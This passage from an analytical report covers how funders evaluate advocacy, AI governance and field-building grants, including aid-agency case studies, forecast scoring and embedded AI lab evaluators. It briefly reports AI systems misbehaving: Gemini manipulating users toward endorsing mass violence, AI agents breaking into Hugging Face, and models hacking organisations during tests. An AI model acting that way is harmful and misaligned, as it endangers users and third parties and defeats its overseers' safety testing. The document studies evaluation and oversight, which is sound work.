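Karnofsky noted that he chose his historical examples for the size of their effects, whether or not those effects were good. Judging advocates by their strategic skill has the same limitation, because a skilled group can get a bad law passed.

Operators who have to report within 72 hours might send hurried, inaccurate reports, or classify fewer accidents as serious. Suppose the clause has a 60 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing 20 units of harm. Its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A weak campaign that raises the chance of passage by 10 percentage points then does an expected 0.2 units of harm, and a skilled one that raises it by 30 points does 0.6.

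Teles and Schmitt could reply that choosing a goal is the funder's job, separate from judging an advocate's skill. Karnofsky advised funders to consider the worst plausible result before making a grant, and to follow ordinary ethics no matter how strongly they believe in a cause. Both points are reasonable, but a funder who admires a group's skill may find it harder to question the group's aims.

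An evaluator can at least check whether the group questions its own assumptions. TNTP's researchers began by asking why schools so rarely replaced poor teachers, found a wider problem with how schools evaluated all teachers, and changed their recommendations. If an institute found that a 72-hour reporting deadline it had supported was producing useless reports, and asked the legislature to extend it, a funder who counted only victories would record the change as a defeat.

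## How demands for evaluation change what organisations do

An institute that expects its funder to count a change of mind as a defeat has a reason to keep defending a deadline that produces useless reports. Ebrahim (2005), in *Accountability myopia*, challenges the assumption that more accountability is always better. He describes two ways in which people view nonprofit accountability too narrowly. They consider an organisation's relationship with each party separately and overlook how these relationships affect one another. They also treat accountability as obeying rules and showing quick results, when it should serve longer-term social change. An organisation can then satisfy its funders while neglecting its mission and learning little from its mistakes.

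Suppose six funders each ask the institute for a quarterly report that takes eight working days to write. No single request is excessive, but together the reports take 48 days a quarter, most of one person's time. None of them goes to the workers the clause is supposed to protect.

### How a reporting requirement changes the work

Suppose one funder also wants measurable results every quarter. Bills rarely pass that often, so the institute counts the briefings it delivers instead, a number that it controls and nobody can dispute. Staff write more briefings and spend less time talking to committee aides, so they may not find out that nobody reads the briefings.

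The requirement can also affect which campaigns the institute chooses. A safe campaign might have a 90 per cent chance of a gain of 10 units, and an ambitious one a 20 per cent chance of a gain of 100. The ambitious campaign has the higher expected value, 20 units against 9, but staff who would lose their grant after a failure will probably choose the safe one.

By the end of the year the institute has delivered 24 briefings against a target of 20. If it admits that they persuaded nobody, it could lose its next grant. It can hide the failure without lying if it reports only the number of briefings.

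*When Reporting Undermines Performance* (Honig, 2018) describes a similar process in aid agencies, where managers who must report success to politicians set targets that generate numbers. Staff who cannot act on what they learn locally also have less reason to learn it. One employee of USAID, the American government's aid agency, told Honig that very few of her colleagues learned much about the world just beyond the embassy walls.

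### What Natsios saw at USAID

Andrew Natsios, who ran USAID for nearly five years until January 2006, argues in *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (2010) that auditors, budget officials and congressional committees had given the agency "Obsessive Measurement Disorder". He claims that the aid programmes easiest to measure do the least to transform a country, because building a competent health ministry takes longer and is harder to measure than vaccinating children.

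His figures suggest a large shift in what the agency did. Health programmes received about 6 per cent of the American foreign aid budget in 1995 and nearly 30 per cent in 2008. Typical programmes once lasted ten years, with a review after five, but by 2010 their time horizon was one year. A new office in the State Department created 400 standard indicators for aid programmes, and the number later rose to 1,100.

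Measurement was only one cause of the growth in health spending. Natsios himself points out that health programmes are popular and that no lobby opposes them. The period also included a large new programme to treat HIV/AIDS, which a president might have wanted even if its results had been hard to measure.

His evidence on staff time should also be interpreted carefully. A former mission director told him that reporting and budget work dominated almost eight months of every year, but only two of those months were spent reviewing and reporting past performance. The rest were spent on budgets, plans and contracts, some of which any agency would need.

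Natsios is more persuasive when he describes particular decisions. In Afghanistan, the Defense Department wanted to judge the education programme by the number of schools built. The military built schools quickly, but the education ministry often did not staff them. Natsios also admits giving in to the pressure himself. When President Bush announced a malaria programme in 2005, Natsios agreed to make it centralised, standardised and measurable if the White House would let USAID run it. The programme reduced infections, but he doubts that local institutions could keep it going if American money stopped.

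### Honig's comparison of nine aid agencies

Natsios had no comparison group, but Honig assembled ratings of more than 9,000 projects that nine aid agencies ran in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013. He wanted to know whether agencies under tighter political control did worse in unpredictable places, where field staff most need to use their own judgement.

He scored each agency's autonomy from 0 to 1 and measured unpredictability with an index of how fragile each state was. Leaving out the control variables, his model implies:

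change in a project's rating for each extra point of fragility = a + b × autonomy

Here a is negative, because projects generally do worse in fragile states, and b is positive, so greater autonomy makes the drop smaller. The model predicts that the least autonomous agency's ratings, on a six-point scale, would be over half a point lower in a country like Nigeria than in one like Armenia. For the most autonomous agency, the gap would be about 0.06 points.

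Most of the ratings came from the agencies themselves, and a 4 from one agency may not mean the same as a 4 from another. Honig therefore compared each agency's projects with the same agency's projects elsewhere. This removes the effect of any agency being consistently generous in its ratings, but it also means that the figures cannot show which agency did best overall. The result held when he controlled for whether project staff, an internal evaluation unit or an outside evaluator had rated the project. He also found no sign that the more autonomous agencies chose different countries or sectors as fragility rose.

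Nine agencies is a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides autonomy. Honig built the autonomy score from survey data on practices such as whether an agency uses the recipient government's own financial systems and whether its aid must be spent on the donor's goods. The score does not count reports or targets. The statistics therefore support his claim about political constraint better than his claim about reporting, for which he relies mainly on case studies.

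In one of these, USAID and its British counterpart, DFID, tried to improve local government in South Africa in the mid-2000s. USAID sent trainers to hold sessions and counted the people who attended, which one participant called counting "bums on seats". The counts were accurate, but staff could tell that the training was failing. DFID placed advisers in municipalities for two or three years and let them set the goals they reported on. Honig judged DFID's project substantially better than USAID's, though it was not an overwhelming success.

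The DFID advisers had both more freedom and much more time with local officials, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reporting. Honig would answer that the two are linked, since USAID chose training partly because it was easy to monitor. USAID later placed some advisers in municipalities, but they had to report things like meetings held and guidelines drafted.

Evidence about nonprofits is much more limited. *How Does Accountability Affect Mission?* (Christensen and Ebrahim, 2006) studied one organisation that served immigrants and refugees, and found that meeting donors' requirements did not necessarily help it achieve its mission. Its managers eased the conflict partly by leaving staff some slack and giving priority to accountability among colleagues. A single case can show that the problem occurs, but not how many nonprofits have changed their programmes to suit a funder's indicators.

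### When a theory of change becomes a contract

Theory-based evaluation should relieve some of this pressure, because a funder who has read a theory of change with a realistic timetable knows not to expect a vote within six months. Brian Atwood, an earlier head of USAID, told Natsios that inspectors wanted new goals every six months and used the results to close programmes, even though some needed five to ten years to achieve anything.

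In 1969 USAID introduced the logical framework, or logframe, which is much like a theory of change. It requires every project document to describe activities, outputs, purposes and goals. Within a few years, 35 other government aid agencies had adopted it. Throughout the period that Natsios complains about, USAID staff therefore had a diagram of how each project should work, but it did not protect them from the problems he describes.

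Shevin and Johnson (2026) argue in *Funders Must Rethink How to Lead Through Tech-Inflected Uncertainty* that grantees often have to force their theories of change into fixed plans and rigid targets. Shevin used to manage a fund at the Ford Foundation, so she has seen this from the funder's side, but the article is an opinion piece and gives no data on how often it happens.

In the clause example, suppose the grant agreement includes the five-link theory and a target of 20 briefings. After the accident in month nine, the sponsor's office needs help with wording and a witness for a hearing. Staff may miss the target if they provide both, but they might lose the best opportunity of the campaign if they finish the briefings instead. They also have reason to hide any evidence that briefings do not persuade legislators, because it would mean they had promised the funder something that does not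 work.

Evaluators can fix their tests in advance and still leave staff free to change the programme, because they only need to decide what evidence would refute a claim, not what staff must do. For example, an institute could drop its briefings in month nine and record why. The evaluator would then test each dated version of the theory against the events it covers.

This works only if the funder does not punish the change. If the funder renews grants based on contribution claims, the institute will again have an incentive to choose which emails the evaluator sees.

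Shevin and Johnson want funders to watch for signs such as new alliances and new ways of talking about an issue, and to be willing to change their goals. Such signs may be a better way to judge a campaign than counting briefings. But a publicised accident could produce both signs without any help from the grantee.

### The case for checking

Staff may be the last to notice that their programme does not work. USAID had built networks of advisers to teach farmers in Asia better methods. When its evaluators asked hundreds of farmers whether the advice was useful, most said no, and the agency phased the advisers out. Natsios recounts this with approval, calling oversight essential and objecting mainly to letting it dominate an agency's work.

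Honig acknowledges that field staff who are given discretion may serve their own interests, favour some people over others, or be wrong. Where a task is routine and the targets match the goal, tight control may improve results. *Managing Better* (Honig, 2020) contrasts building a road with building a justice system, where measurement works badly. A World Bank executive director told Honig that targets did not produce what the director wanted, but were the only way to influence the organisation at all.

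Natsios's claim that the most valuable work is the least measurable could also be used to defend almost any programme, because nobody can show that a programme has no benefits if its benefits can't be measured. He weakens the claim by citing a statistical study of 20 years of American spending on democracy programmes, which found a positive effect that continued to grow after the first year. The study suggests that researchers can measure some slow results if they wait long enough.

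Without any records, a funder has to rely mostly on acquaintance, which favours insiders. Records let a small, unknown group show its results, but heavy requirements favour insiders too. Natsios says that USAID's administrative costs were the same for a $1 million grant to a small organisation as for a $20 million contract with a large one. If compliance cost $100,000, it would take 10 per cent of the small grant and 0.5 per cent of the large contract. Newcomers probably do best when a funder asks for a little evidence and checks it.

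Light monitoring doesn't have to distort the work. *A study of accountability in two organizational learning frameworks* found that accountability helped learning in one Royal Air Force system and harmed it in another. DFID's advisers in South Africa had to report on goals they had set themselves. A funder could accept the same two-page report that an institute sends to its other funders, ask what went wrong as well as what went right, and check a few of the claims.

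Funders who want to loosen control face two difficulties. Honig (2018), in *Navigation by Judgment*, points out that people notice when staff do something they should not have done, but seldom notice what tight rules kept them from doing. This biases organisations towards too much control. Removing rules may also achieve little if staff still fear blame. DFID gave its staff more freedom but also made one officer responsible for each project, and Honig thinks many of these officers became cautious to protect themselves.

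Honig's evidence suggests that judgement works better than targets when work is unpredictable and its results are hard to verify, as in a campaign over a bill. The institute's funder therefore has reason to drop the target of 20 briefings, but it should still ask whether anyone read them.

### Measuring only as far as control and knowledge reach

In *What Impact?* (2014), Ebrahim and Rangan propose that not every organisation should try to measure its long-term impact. An organisation should choose how far to measure along the chain from activities to social change based on how much it controls the results and how well people understand what causes them. A group that hands out emergency food can reasonably count the meals, while a group that controls more of the process and has good evidence that each step leads to the next can be held to results further along the chain.

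The proposal would give the institute a short list of things to measure.

| Stage | The institute's control | Knowledge of what causes it | What the institute should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draft reaches the committee in time | Almost complete | Good | Measure it |
| Staff use the draft | Some | Fair, if the files are available | Measure it where possible |
| The legislature passes the clause | Little | Poor, because the accident and the coalition also matter | Record the vote without claiming credit |
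| Fewer workers are hurt | Almost none | Very poor | Leave it to researchers who can compare several states |

The institute would no longer have to tell its funders that it won the clause, so it would have less reason to exaggerate. It would also save the cost of studying accident rates it could not explain.

The funder's most important question is whether the campaign changed the law, but the institute would stop measuring just before that point. It could report success for years while writing excellent drafts for bills that never pass. Following Weiss's advice to test the central but doubtful assumptions would instead mean evaluating the links that people understand least.

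Organisations may also overestimate what they know. The planners of the London lung disease programme would have missed their mistake if they had measured only whether practices followed the guidelines.

The funder could keep the short list for routine reports and pay outsiders to study the later links. With 20 grantees, it might choose four at random each year, giving every grantee a one in five chance of a full investigation. The institute would spend little time on reporting in most years, but it could not count on choosing which of its campaigns an evaluator examined.

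## Whether these methods can assess AI governance work

People who work on AI governance try to change the laws, standards and company policies that determine how developers build and release AI systems. Their campaigns often resemble the one for the 72-hour clause, in that a few people make the decision, several groups want the same thing, and outside events affect the timing. A funder would want to know whether the work changed a policy, whether the policy changed what companies or governments did, and whether that change was good in the long run.

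Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit, found that 13 of 22 large donors could not tell whether AI governance work achieves anything. The 13 included four of the six donors who worked at leading AI laboratories, and people there should be better placed than most to notice an effect. The sample is small, and it shows what donors know rather than what the work has achieved.

### How funders judge the work now

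Funders and grantees write most of the public accounts of what AI governance grants have done. Independent evaluations like the one of MFAN, a foreign aid coalition, are hard to find. In *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance*, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommends a group that hopes to influence AI companies and governments. Founders Pledge lists the group's workshops, reports and advice to donors, but names no change in any institution that would show whether these activities had worked.

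Longview advises donors and also runs a fund, so contributors to the fund don't have to investigate each organisation's budget, track record and chances of finding money elsewhere. Those chances help establish what would have happened without the grant. If nobody else would have paid for a campaign for a law, the grant made the campaign possible, but the law might still have passed without the campaign.

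In *lukeprog's quick takes*, the head of AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy credits most of the field's concrete progress to dozens of people who worked for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples of that progress include export controls on AI chips and the EU's draft code of practice for AI developers. He may well be right, but such work leaves little evidence, so outsiders would struggle to confirm that any one of these people was needed.

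In 2025 the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for AI safety rules, ran out of money and shut down. Its former head then claimed that the five largest institutional funders of AI safety applied no formal criteria to most governance applications. Open Philanthropy had told the centre that its counterfactual impact fell short of the standard for advocacy groups, but had not told it how it estimated that impact.

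Some grantmakers defended their approach. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants, said that no functional fund had formalised criteria. Another had concluded that funders mostly had to rely on their best qualitative guess because cost-effectiveness was so hard to estimate. A third worried that if funders counted meetings, advocates would schedule many pointless ones.

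Open Philanthropy had published a list of considerations that included an applicant's theory of change, track record and strategic judgement. Reviewers at the Long-Term Future Fund scored applications from −5 to 5. The claim that there were no criteria therefore goes too far, but neither funder published how much weight it gave each consideration, and an applicant would struggle to challenge a score of 2 without knowing the reasons for it.

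The former head had an interest in the dispute because these funders had turned him down. He also took his model from homelessness services, where he had awarded points for results such as the share of clients who got health insurance. Those programmes have many clients and quick results. For lobbying, he suggested counting things like meetings with politicians, press mentions and edits to bills. Such a scoring system could make a funder more consistent, but someone would still have to find out whether legislators would have made the edits anyway.

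### Scoring grantees' forecasts

Some advisers to large donors want funders to monitor policy grants with forecasts. Before the grant is paid, the funder and the grantee agree in writing on a few results, and the grantee gives each one a probability. Once a year, they record which results happened and which didn't. The results should depend on other people's decisions, because a grantee can always produce more reports. One group presented its 20 policy recommendations as a success, and admitted only when pressed that policymakers had at least partly implemented only four of them.

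A climate advocacy group agreed to such a list in 2025. It gave itself a 25 per cent chance of protecting a federal loan subsidy, a 60 per cent chance of preserving tax credits for advanced geothermal and nuclear power, and a 65 per cent chance of seeing Congress pass a bipartisan bill on permits. A donor can check all three outcomes without interpreting a report.

The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score:

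score = average of (probability − result)²

The result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a grantee gives three events probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the first happens. Its score is (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.09) / 3, or about 0.16. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answered 0.5 would get 0.25.

A grantee can get a better score by choosing easier targets. One that correctly gives every target a 95 per cent chance will average about 0.05, while one that correctly gives every target a 30 per cent chance will average 0.21, although the second may be doing much more ambitious work. A funder should therefore also check each grantee's calibration, meaning whether events it gives a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time. This check requires many forecasts, because with only ten independent targets at 30 per cent, a perfectly calibrated grantee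 would achieve one or none about 15 per cent of the time.

Good calibration also does not show a funder whether the institute's work caused an outcome. If the institute gives the clause a 60 per cent chance, and that chance would have been 60 per cent without its campaign, its forecast is accurate even though the campaign had no effect.

Funders could ask applicants for two probabilities of success, one with the grant and one without it, like the estimates that Huttner and colleagues describe for the oil shale campaign. A funder can score only one of each pair, because it either makes the grant or doesn't. But it could collect both forecasts from every serious applicant and later score the "without" forecasts for campaigns that neither it nor anyone else funded. If those campaigns won far more often than the applicants had predicted, the funder would know that applicants understate their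 chances without the grant. Asking outsiders for forecasts too would be safer, since applicants gain by giving a low probability of success without the grant.

Shevin and Johnson's objection to rigid targets applies only in part to forecasts, because a grantee who gives a goal a 20 per cent probability has already acknowledged that it may not be met. Grantees could also replace a target when circumstances change, as long as the old one stays on the record. Advocates of forecasts think the yearly reporting takes about half a day, though it would take much longer if six funders each wanted a different list.

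### A claim to have changed Gemini

Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) explains why the charity gave $500,000 to a team at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models. FAR.AI had found that Google's Gemini would try to manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused the same request when someone made it directly. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests for manipulation, and Gemini's compliance with such requests fell by more than 50 percentage points. The claim is that FAR.AI changed Google's testing policy and, through it, Gemini's behaviour.

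Founders Pledge quotes nothing from Google, and a funder explaining a grant has reason to present the grantee favorably. The four tests from process tracing show how strong the evidence is.

| Evidence | Test it could pass | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI disclosed the problem before Google acted | Hoop | Google may already have planned the work |
| Compliance fell sharply on the topics FAR.AI had tested | Hoop | Better safety training in general could have the same effect |
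| Google built its own manipulation tests | Straw in the wind | Google had its own reasons to build them |
| A Google record that gives FAR.AI's finding as the reason for the change, which Founders Pledge does not offer | Smoking gun | Google might have found the problem itself a few months later |

The third row is weak because, according to the same Founders Pledge article, Google is the only major laboratory that formally tracks manipulation in its published safety framework. A company that already worried about manipulation would be more likely than its competitors to build such tests without FAR.AI.

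An evaluator could learn more by testing old and new versions of Gemini on topics FAR.AI never tried. If compliance fell only on FAR.AI's topics, Google probably responded to FAR.AI's results. That would be good evidence of influence but a bad sign for safety, because Google may have fixed the examples and left the underlying problem. If compliance fell by the same amount on all topics, users would be safer, but it would be harder to show that FAR.AI contributed.

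Founders Pledge also claims that the EvalEval Coalition, a group of about 400 members, designed a standard format for recording AI test results, and that CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, adopted it. This claim would be easier to check. Finding the format in CAISI's files would be smoking-gun evidence that CAISI used the coalition's work, but not that it needed it.

Both claims have weaker evidence than an older example from nuclear policy. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* recounts how Ash Carter and others wrote a report on the Soviet nuclear arsenal as the Soviet Union was breaking up. They presented it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who later that year introduced a bill to help former Soviet states dismantle their weapons. Nunn said the report had an "astounding effect" on him and other senators, and Carter helped draft the bill.

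The briefing passes a hoop test. Carter's part in the drafting comes close to a smoking gun for the claim that he and his coauthors shaped the bill. Nunn's remark is stronger evidence than ordinary thanks because he described an effect on other senators, and an evaluator could have asked them about it. But the break-up of a nuclear power would have alarmed senators even without the report, so the evidence shows much more about who shaped the law than about whether Congress would have acted without them.

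### Why two laboratories agreed to let evaluators in

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. He also promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's safety practices (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Sam Altman, the head of its rival OpenAI, replied that this "is a great idea, and we will do the same". Any group that had campaigned for outside scrutiny could claim to have contributed to these promises, but an evaluator would have trouble separating the possible causes because so many had arisen within a few months.

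Anthropic's own thinking is one of them. In June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move too slowly for AI. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wanted the law to require tests by qualified third parties, and he wanted a government agency that could block dangerous models. He therefore supported outside testing before the summer's security incidents, although testing a model before release is much less intrusive than having evaluators in the building.

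In July OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during security tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer. According to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, his other main reason for slowing AI development was the Hugging Face attack. His explanation deserves some weight, but an executive would probably give safety reasons in public whatever his real motive.

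In a July letter reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading laboratories also asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier". Amodei used nearly the same words in the title of his essay, which suggests that the letter influenced how he framed his proposal, unless the phrase was already common inside the laboratories. But the letter did not mention embedded evaluators, so the shared wording is not evidence that its signatories won that commitment. An Anthropic researcher also resigned in the week of the essay, warning that AI could kill everyone.

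A growing number of lawmakers wanted new rules, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers dismissed the essay as marketing for the sale. The dates help assess some of these explanations, but not all.

| Possible cause | When it appeared | What would support it over the others |
|---|---|---|
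| Anthropic's existing plans | June or earlier | A plan for permanent evaluators, dated before the July incidents |
| The security incidents | July | An internal review of an incident that first proposes the idea |
| Pressure from employees | July to September | Messages in which managers offer evaluators in response to staff concerns |
| Outside advocacy | Unclear | A proposal with the same terms, sent to Anthropic before it had its own |
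| Legal pressure | Building by September | Advice that evaluators would help to head off a law or an investigation |
| The share sales | Under way by September | Advice that investors would want outside checks |

The White House accord, in which six technology companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, came on 29 September, so it cannot have caused the earlier promises, although officials might already have been discussing it with the companies. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of the laboratories also became public only at the end of the month, but companies can learn of an investigation earlier. An evaluator should date each possible cause from when Anthropic learned of it.

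Comparing laboratories does not help much. Anthropic and OpenAI both made the promise and both had serious incidents, which fits the idea that the incidents mattered. But they were also the two leading developers and were both planning share sales, and either of these might also explain the promise.

OpenAI's promise is easier to explain than Anthropic's. Altman made it on the same day as Amodei's announcement and said he was doing the same thing, so the announcement almost certainly determined the timing. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Altman saying that his company had spent weeks discussing how to pace AI development. If an OpenAI plan for embedded evaluators from August were found, it would show that Amodei had only brought the promise forward.

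The most likely explanation for Anthropic may be a causal package in which Amodei already favoured outside testing and the incidents made a stronger version urgent. An advocacy group would then do better to claim influence over a particular term of the testing arrangement. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which evaluators argued that nobody with other significant business at a laboratory should be embedded there. Anthropic had chosen the consultancy Accenture, with which it already ran a joint business group, as its first embedded evaluator. Someone assessing the letter's influence could check whether Anthropic's conditions changed afterward. A later requirement that evaluators be financially independent would be weak evidence on its own, because Anthropic was already discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover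 their own costs.

### Whether the promises changed conduct

Several laboratories made a similar promise in 2023, when they agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) found that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had followed through by June 2024, but that it was uncertain whether OpenAI had given access before release. An evaluator who looked only at the announcement would have counted all of them as successes.

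Anthropic's new promise led to a visible change. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company announced on 15 October that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had begun working inside the company, with nearly the same access as its own risk evaluators. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only passages that fall into narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

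OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo planned to have six people work inside OpenAI for four months. But thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise, because each group gets the access OpenAI thinks its assessment needs, which is less than an employee has. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord. An evaluator would have to ask whether the company was keeping Altman's promise, the accord, or both.

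Formal access may also matter less than whether staff feel free to talk. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. If staff are now afraid to speak, evaluators with formal access could still miss the most important problems.

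Showing that evaluators changed what a laboratory did would require a dated record of a problem they raised, the laboratory's plans beforehand, and what it did next. A postponed release would be persuasive evidence if internal documents showed that managers had intended to go ahead. Embedded evaluators can see such documents, so they are better placed than almost any evaluator of a legislative campaign. But they also have an interest in the answer, because their work looks more valuable if laboratories act on it, so another group should judge how much difference they made.

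Some changes in conduct are much easier to measure. For example, anyone with access to two versions of Gemini can ask both the same thousand questions. But NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, as saying that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. An evaluator can therefore sometimes show that a policy changed a model's test results without knowing whether it changed how the model behaves with millions of users.

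### Whether the change was good in the long run

Embedded evaluators might catch a dangerous model before release. They might also reassure lawmakers into dropping a bill that would have protected the public better. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed Anthropic's voluntary actions as steps towards them, which counts a little against this worry. But a company can support laws in general and oppose most of the bills that come to a vote.

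Process tracing cannot settle which of these effects is larger over several decades, because most of the relevant events have not happened yet. Waiting for them may not help much. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe from AI this century is 10 per cent without embedded evaluators, and the claim is that they halve it. If no catastrophe happens, the likelihood ratio in favour of that claim over no effect is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. Somebody who was 30 per cent confident in the claim at the start would be 31 per cent confident by the end of the century.

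Most grants aim at far smaller effects than that. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund suggested comparing projects by "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of catastrophe. A grant that prevented 100 of them would lower a 10 per cent risk to 9.99 per cent. A century without a catastrophe would then give a likelihood ratio of about 1.0001. The unit may help a funder state its guesses consistently, but no evaluation could check those guesses.

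Evaluators can still test some of the steps in a long-run argument. If critics say that voluntary promises delay legislation, evaluators can look for lawmakers who cited the promises when they dropped a bill. If supporters say that embedded evaluators find problems the laboratories miss, they can check whether METR's reports describe any. Evidence for such a step leaves the final effect unknown, but evidence against it should make a funder less confident in the whole argument.

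People would disagree about some of these policies even if they could predict the results. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Slowing AI down could lead to more deaths like this by delaying cures, while it lowers the risk of a catastrophe. Before paying for a campaign, a funder has to decide how many such deaths it would accept for a given reduction in that risk, because an evaluator can later tell it only whether the campaign achieved its goal.

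## Whether these methods can assess field-building

Field-building supplies the people, organisations, knowledge and funding that a new area of research or policy needs. For example, an AI laboratory can let outside evaluators in only if there are people trained for the work and organisations to employ them. Evaluators of field-building usually look for growth in five things.

| What may grow | What an evaluator can count | What could mislead the evaluator |
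|---|---|---|
| People | Researchers who joined the field and stayed | Some would have joined anyway |
| Organisations | New groups, and who works with whom | A group may survive only while one funder pays for it |
| Shared knowledge | Papers, courses and common definitions | People can publish more without learning more |
| Funding | The number of funders and how much each gives | One donor may supply most of the money |
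| Standing | Officials and universities that take the subject seriously | An accident in the news may have raised its standing |

### Four fields that funders tried to build

Bridgespan, an American consultancy for nonprofits and foundations, reviewed four such evaluations in July 2026. *Evaluating Field-Level Progress Toward Systems Change* (Nothmann, Farnham and colleagues, 2026) sets out the firm's own framework of six characteristics: a body of research, a varied set of people and organisations, an agenda, infrastructure that connects them, enough money, and a clear role for public bodies.

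Bridgespan drew the framework from fields that had already succeeded, such as marriage equality and tobacco control. Fields that stalled may have had the same six characteristics, so an evaluator who finds all of them in a field cannot infer that it will succeed.

In three of the four cases, the evaluators looked mainly at relationships. The Student Experience Research Network grew from a small group of researchers into a network connecting hundreds of people in research, schools, policy and philanthropy. The Carnegie foundation spent fairly little on links between families and schools, but its evaluator found that it had drawn in other funders and inspired new organisations. Liberation Ventures brought the idea of reparations to wealthy donors. Its evaluators warned that it might become a gatekeeper and overshadow grassroots groups, a risk that the amount of money it raised would not reveal.

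Nothmann and colleagues also advise funders to use an evaluation to attract new money to the field. That gives everyone involved a reason to want a favourable report, so an evaluator would do well to choose the tests in advance.

### The early mathematics case

The fourth evaluation has the most detail. Between 2011 and 2023 the Heising-Simons Foundation spent about $107 million on mathematics for children up to eight, through 194 grants to 84 organisations. It paid for teaching materials, teacher training and a research network across 12 universities. One grantee worked with laundromats to offer lessons during waiting time. The foundation then hired Kelefors Education Partners to find out what had changed in the field and how its grants had contributed.

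Leading early childhood journals published 50 articles on early mathematics in the five years before 2012 and 304 from 2018 to 2022. Heising-Simons Foundation's *Early Math* (2024), the evaluators' summary, reports that 59 per cent of surveyed grantees thought policymakers gave the subject more priority than a decade earlier. Yet national mathematics scores for fourth-graders were flat from 2011 to 2019 and fell sharply by 2022, after the pandemic.

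Researchers in the foundation's own network counted the articles. Their count would be weaker evidence of field-building if the journals had also published more articles overall. A rival explanation for the increase is a 2007 study that linked early mathematics to later success at school. Research of this kind persuaded the foundation to invest, and the study could have drawn in other researchers without any grants.

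The grantee survey is weaker evidence because grantees depend on the foundation's money. Also, 70 per cent of them had come to early mathematics from other fields during the period, so most could not compare the field with their own experience of it ten years earlier. For this reason, Nothmann and colleagues recommend assessing a field at the start.

The evaluators' strongest counterfactual claim is that people think the foundation's networks would probably not have existed without it. An evaluator could test this by asking whether the researchers had sought money elsewhere and how other funders replied. It would be better not to rely on people like the evaluation's advisers for the answer, since at least two had led organisations the foundation funded.

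Researchers tested one part of the portfolio more strictly. Making Pre-K Count gave New York preschools a mathematics curriculum and trained their teachers, and High 5s was a mathematics club for kindergartners. According to Education Week's *These early math supports translated to gains later on for vulnerable students* (2021), neither programme on its own produced significant lasting gains in mathematics by third grade, but children who had both did significantly better. MDRC's *Long-Term Effects of Enhanced Early Childhood Math Instruction* describes the combined effect as moderate. The Heising-Simons Foundation helped pay for the programmes and the research. The result shows that early mathematics teaching can work, but not that the foundation's other grants brought more of it into classrooms.

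### Where AI safety fellows end up

MATS is a fellowship that places people with experienced AI safety researchers. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46 per cent) replied. Of those who replied, 78 per cent were doing research on AI alignment or control, which aims to keep AI systems doing what people intend.

The missing replies matter a great deal. About 157 people must have received the survey, and about 56 reported doing this research. If none of the people who didn't reply were doing it, the true share would be 36 per cent, and if all of them were, it would be 90 per cent. The true share is probably far from both extremes, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer its surveys.

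A second survey in 2025 had 123 respondents. MATS warns that they were mostly engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. The published analysis concludes that alumni credit connections and credentials more often than skills, but "increased research/technical skill" was the most common answer in its table, with 32 mentions against 30 for a stronger CV. In one cohort of 18 respondents, 94 per cent are listed under AI safety organisations and 100 per cent under leading AI laboratories. These categories clearly overlap, so the percentages do not show how many people work on safety.

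In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined 647 LinkedIn profiles of alumni from nine fellowships instead of using a survey. About 80 per cent of the alumni still seemed to be working in AI safety, though he had no formal definition of such work and calls the figure preliminary. People who left the field may also be less likely to list a fellowship on their profile.

### What the money bought

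Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, checked the outcomes of 23 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made in 2018 and 2019. He judged that 11 had done as well as expected or better and six had not. He found very little information about the other six, which had received 36 per cent of the money, so the success rate could be anywhere from 48 to 74 per cent.

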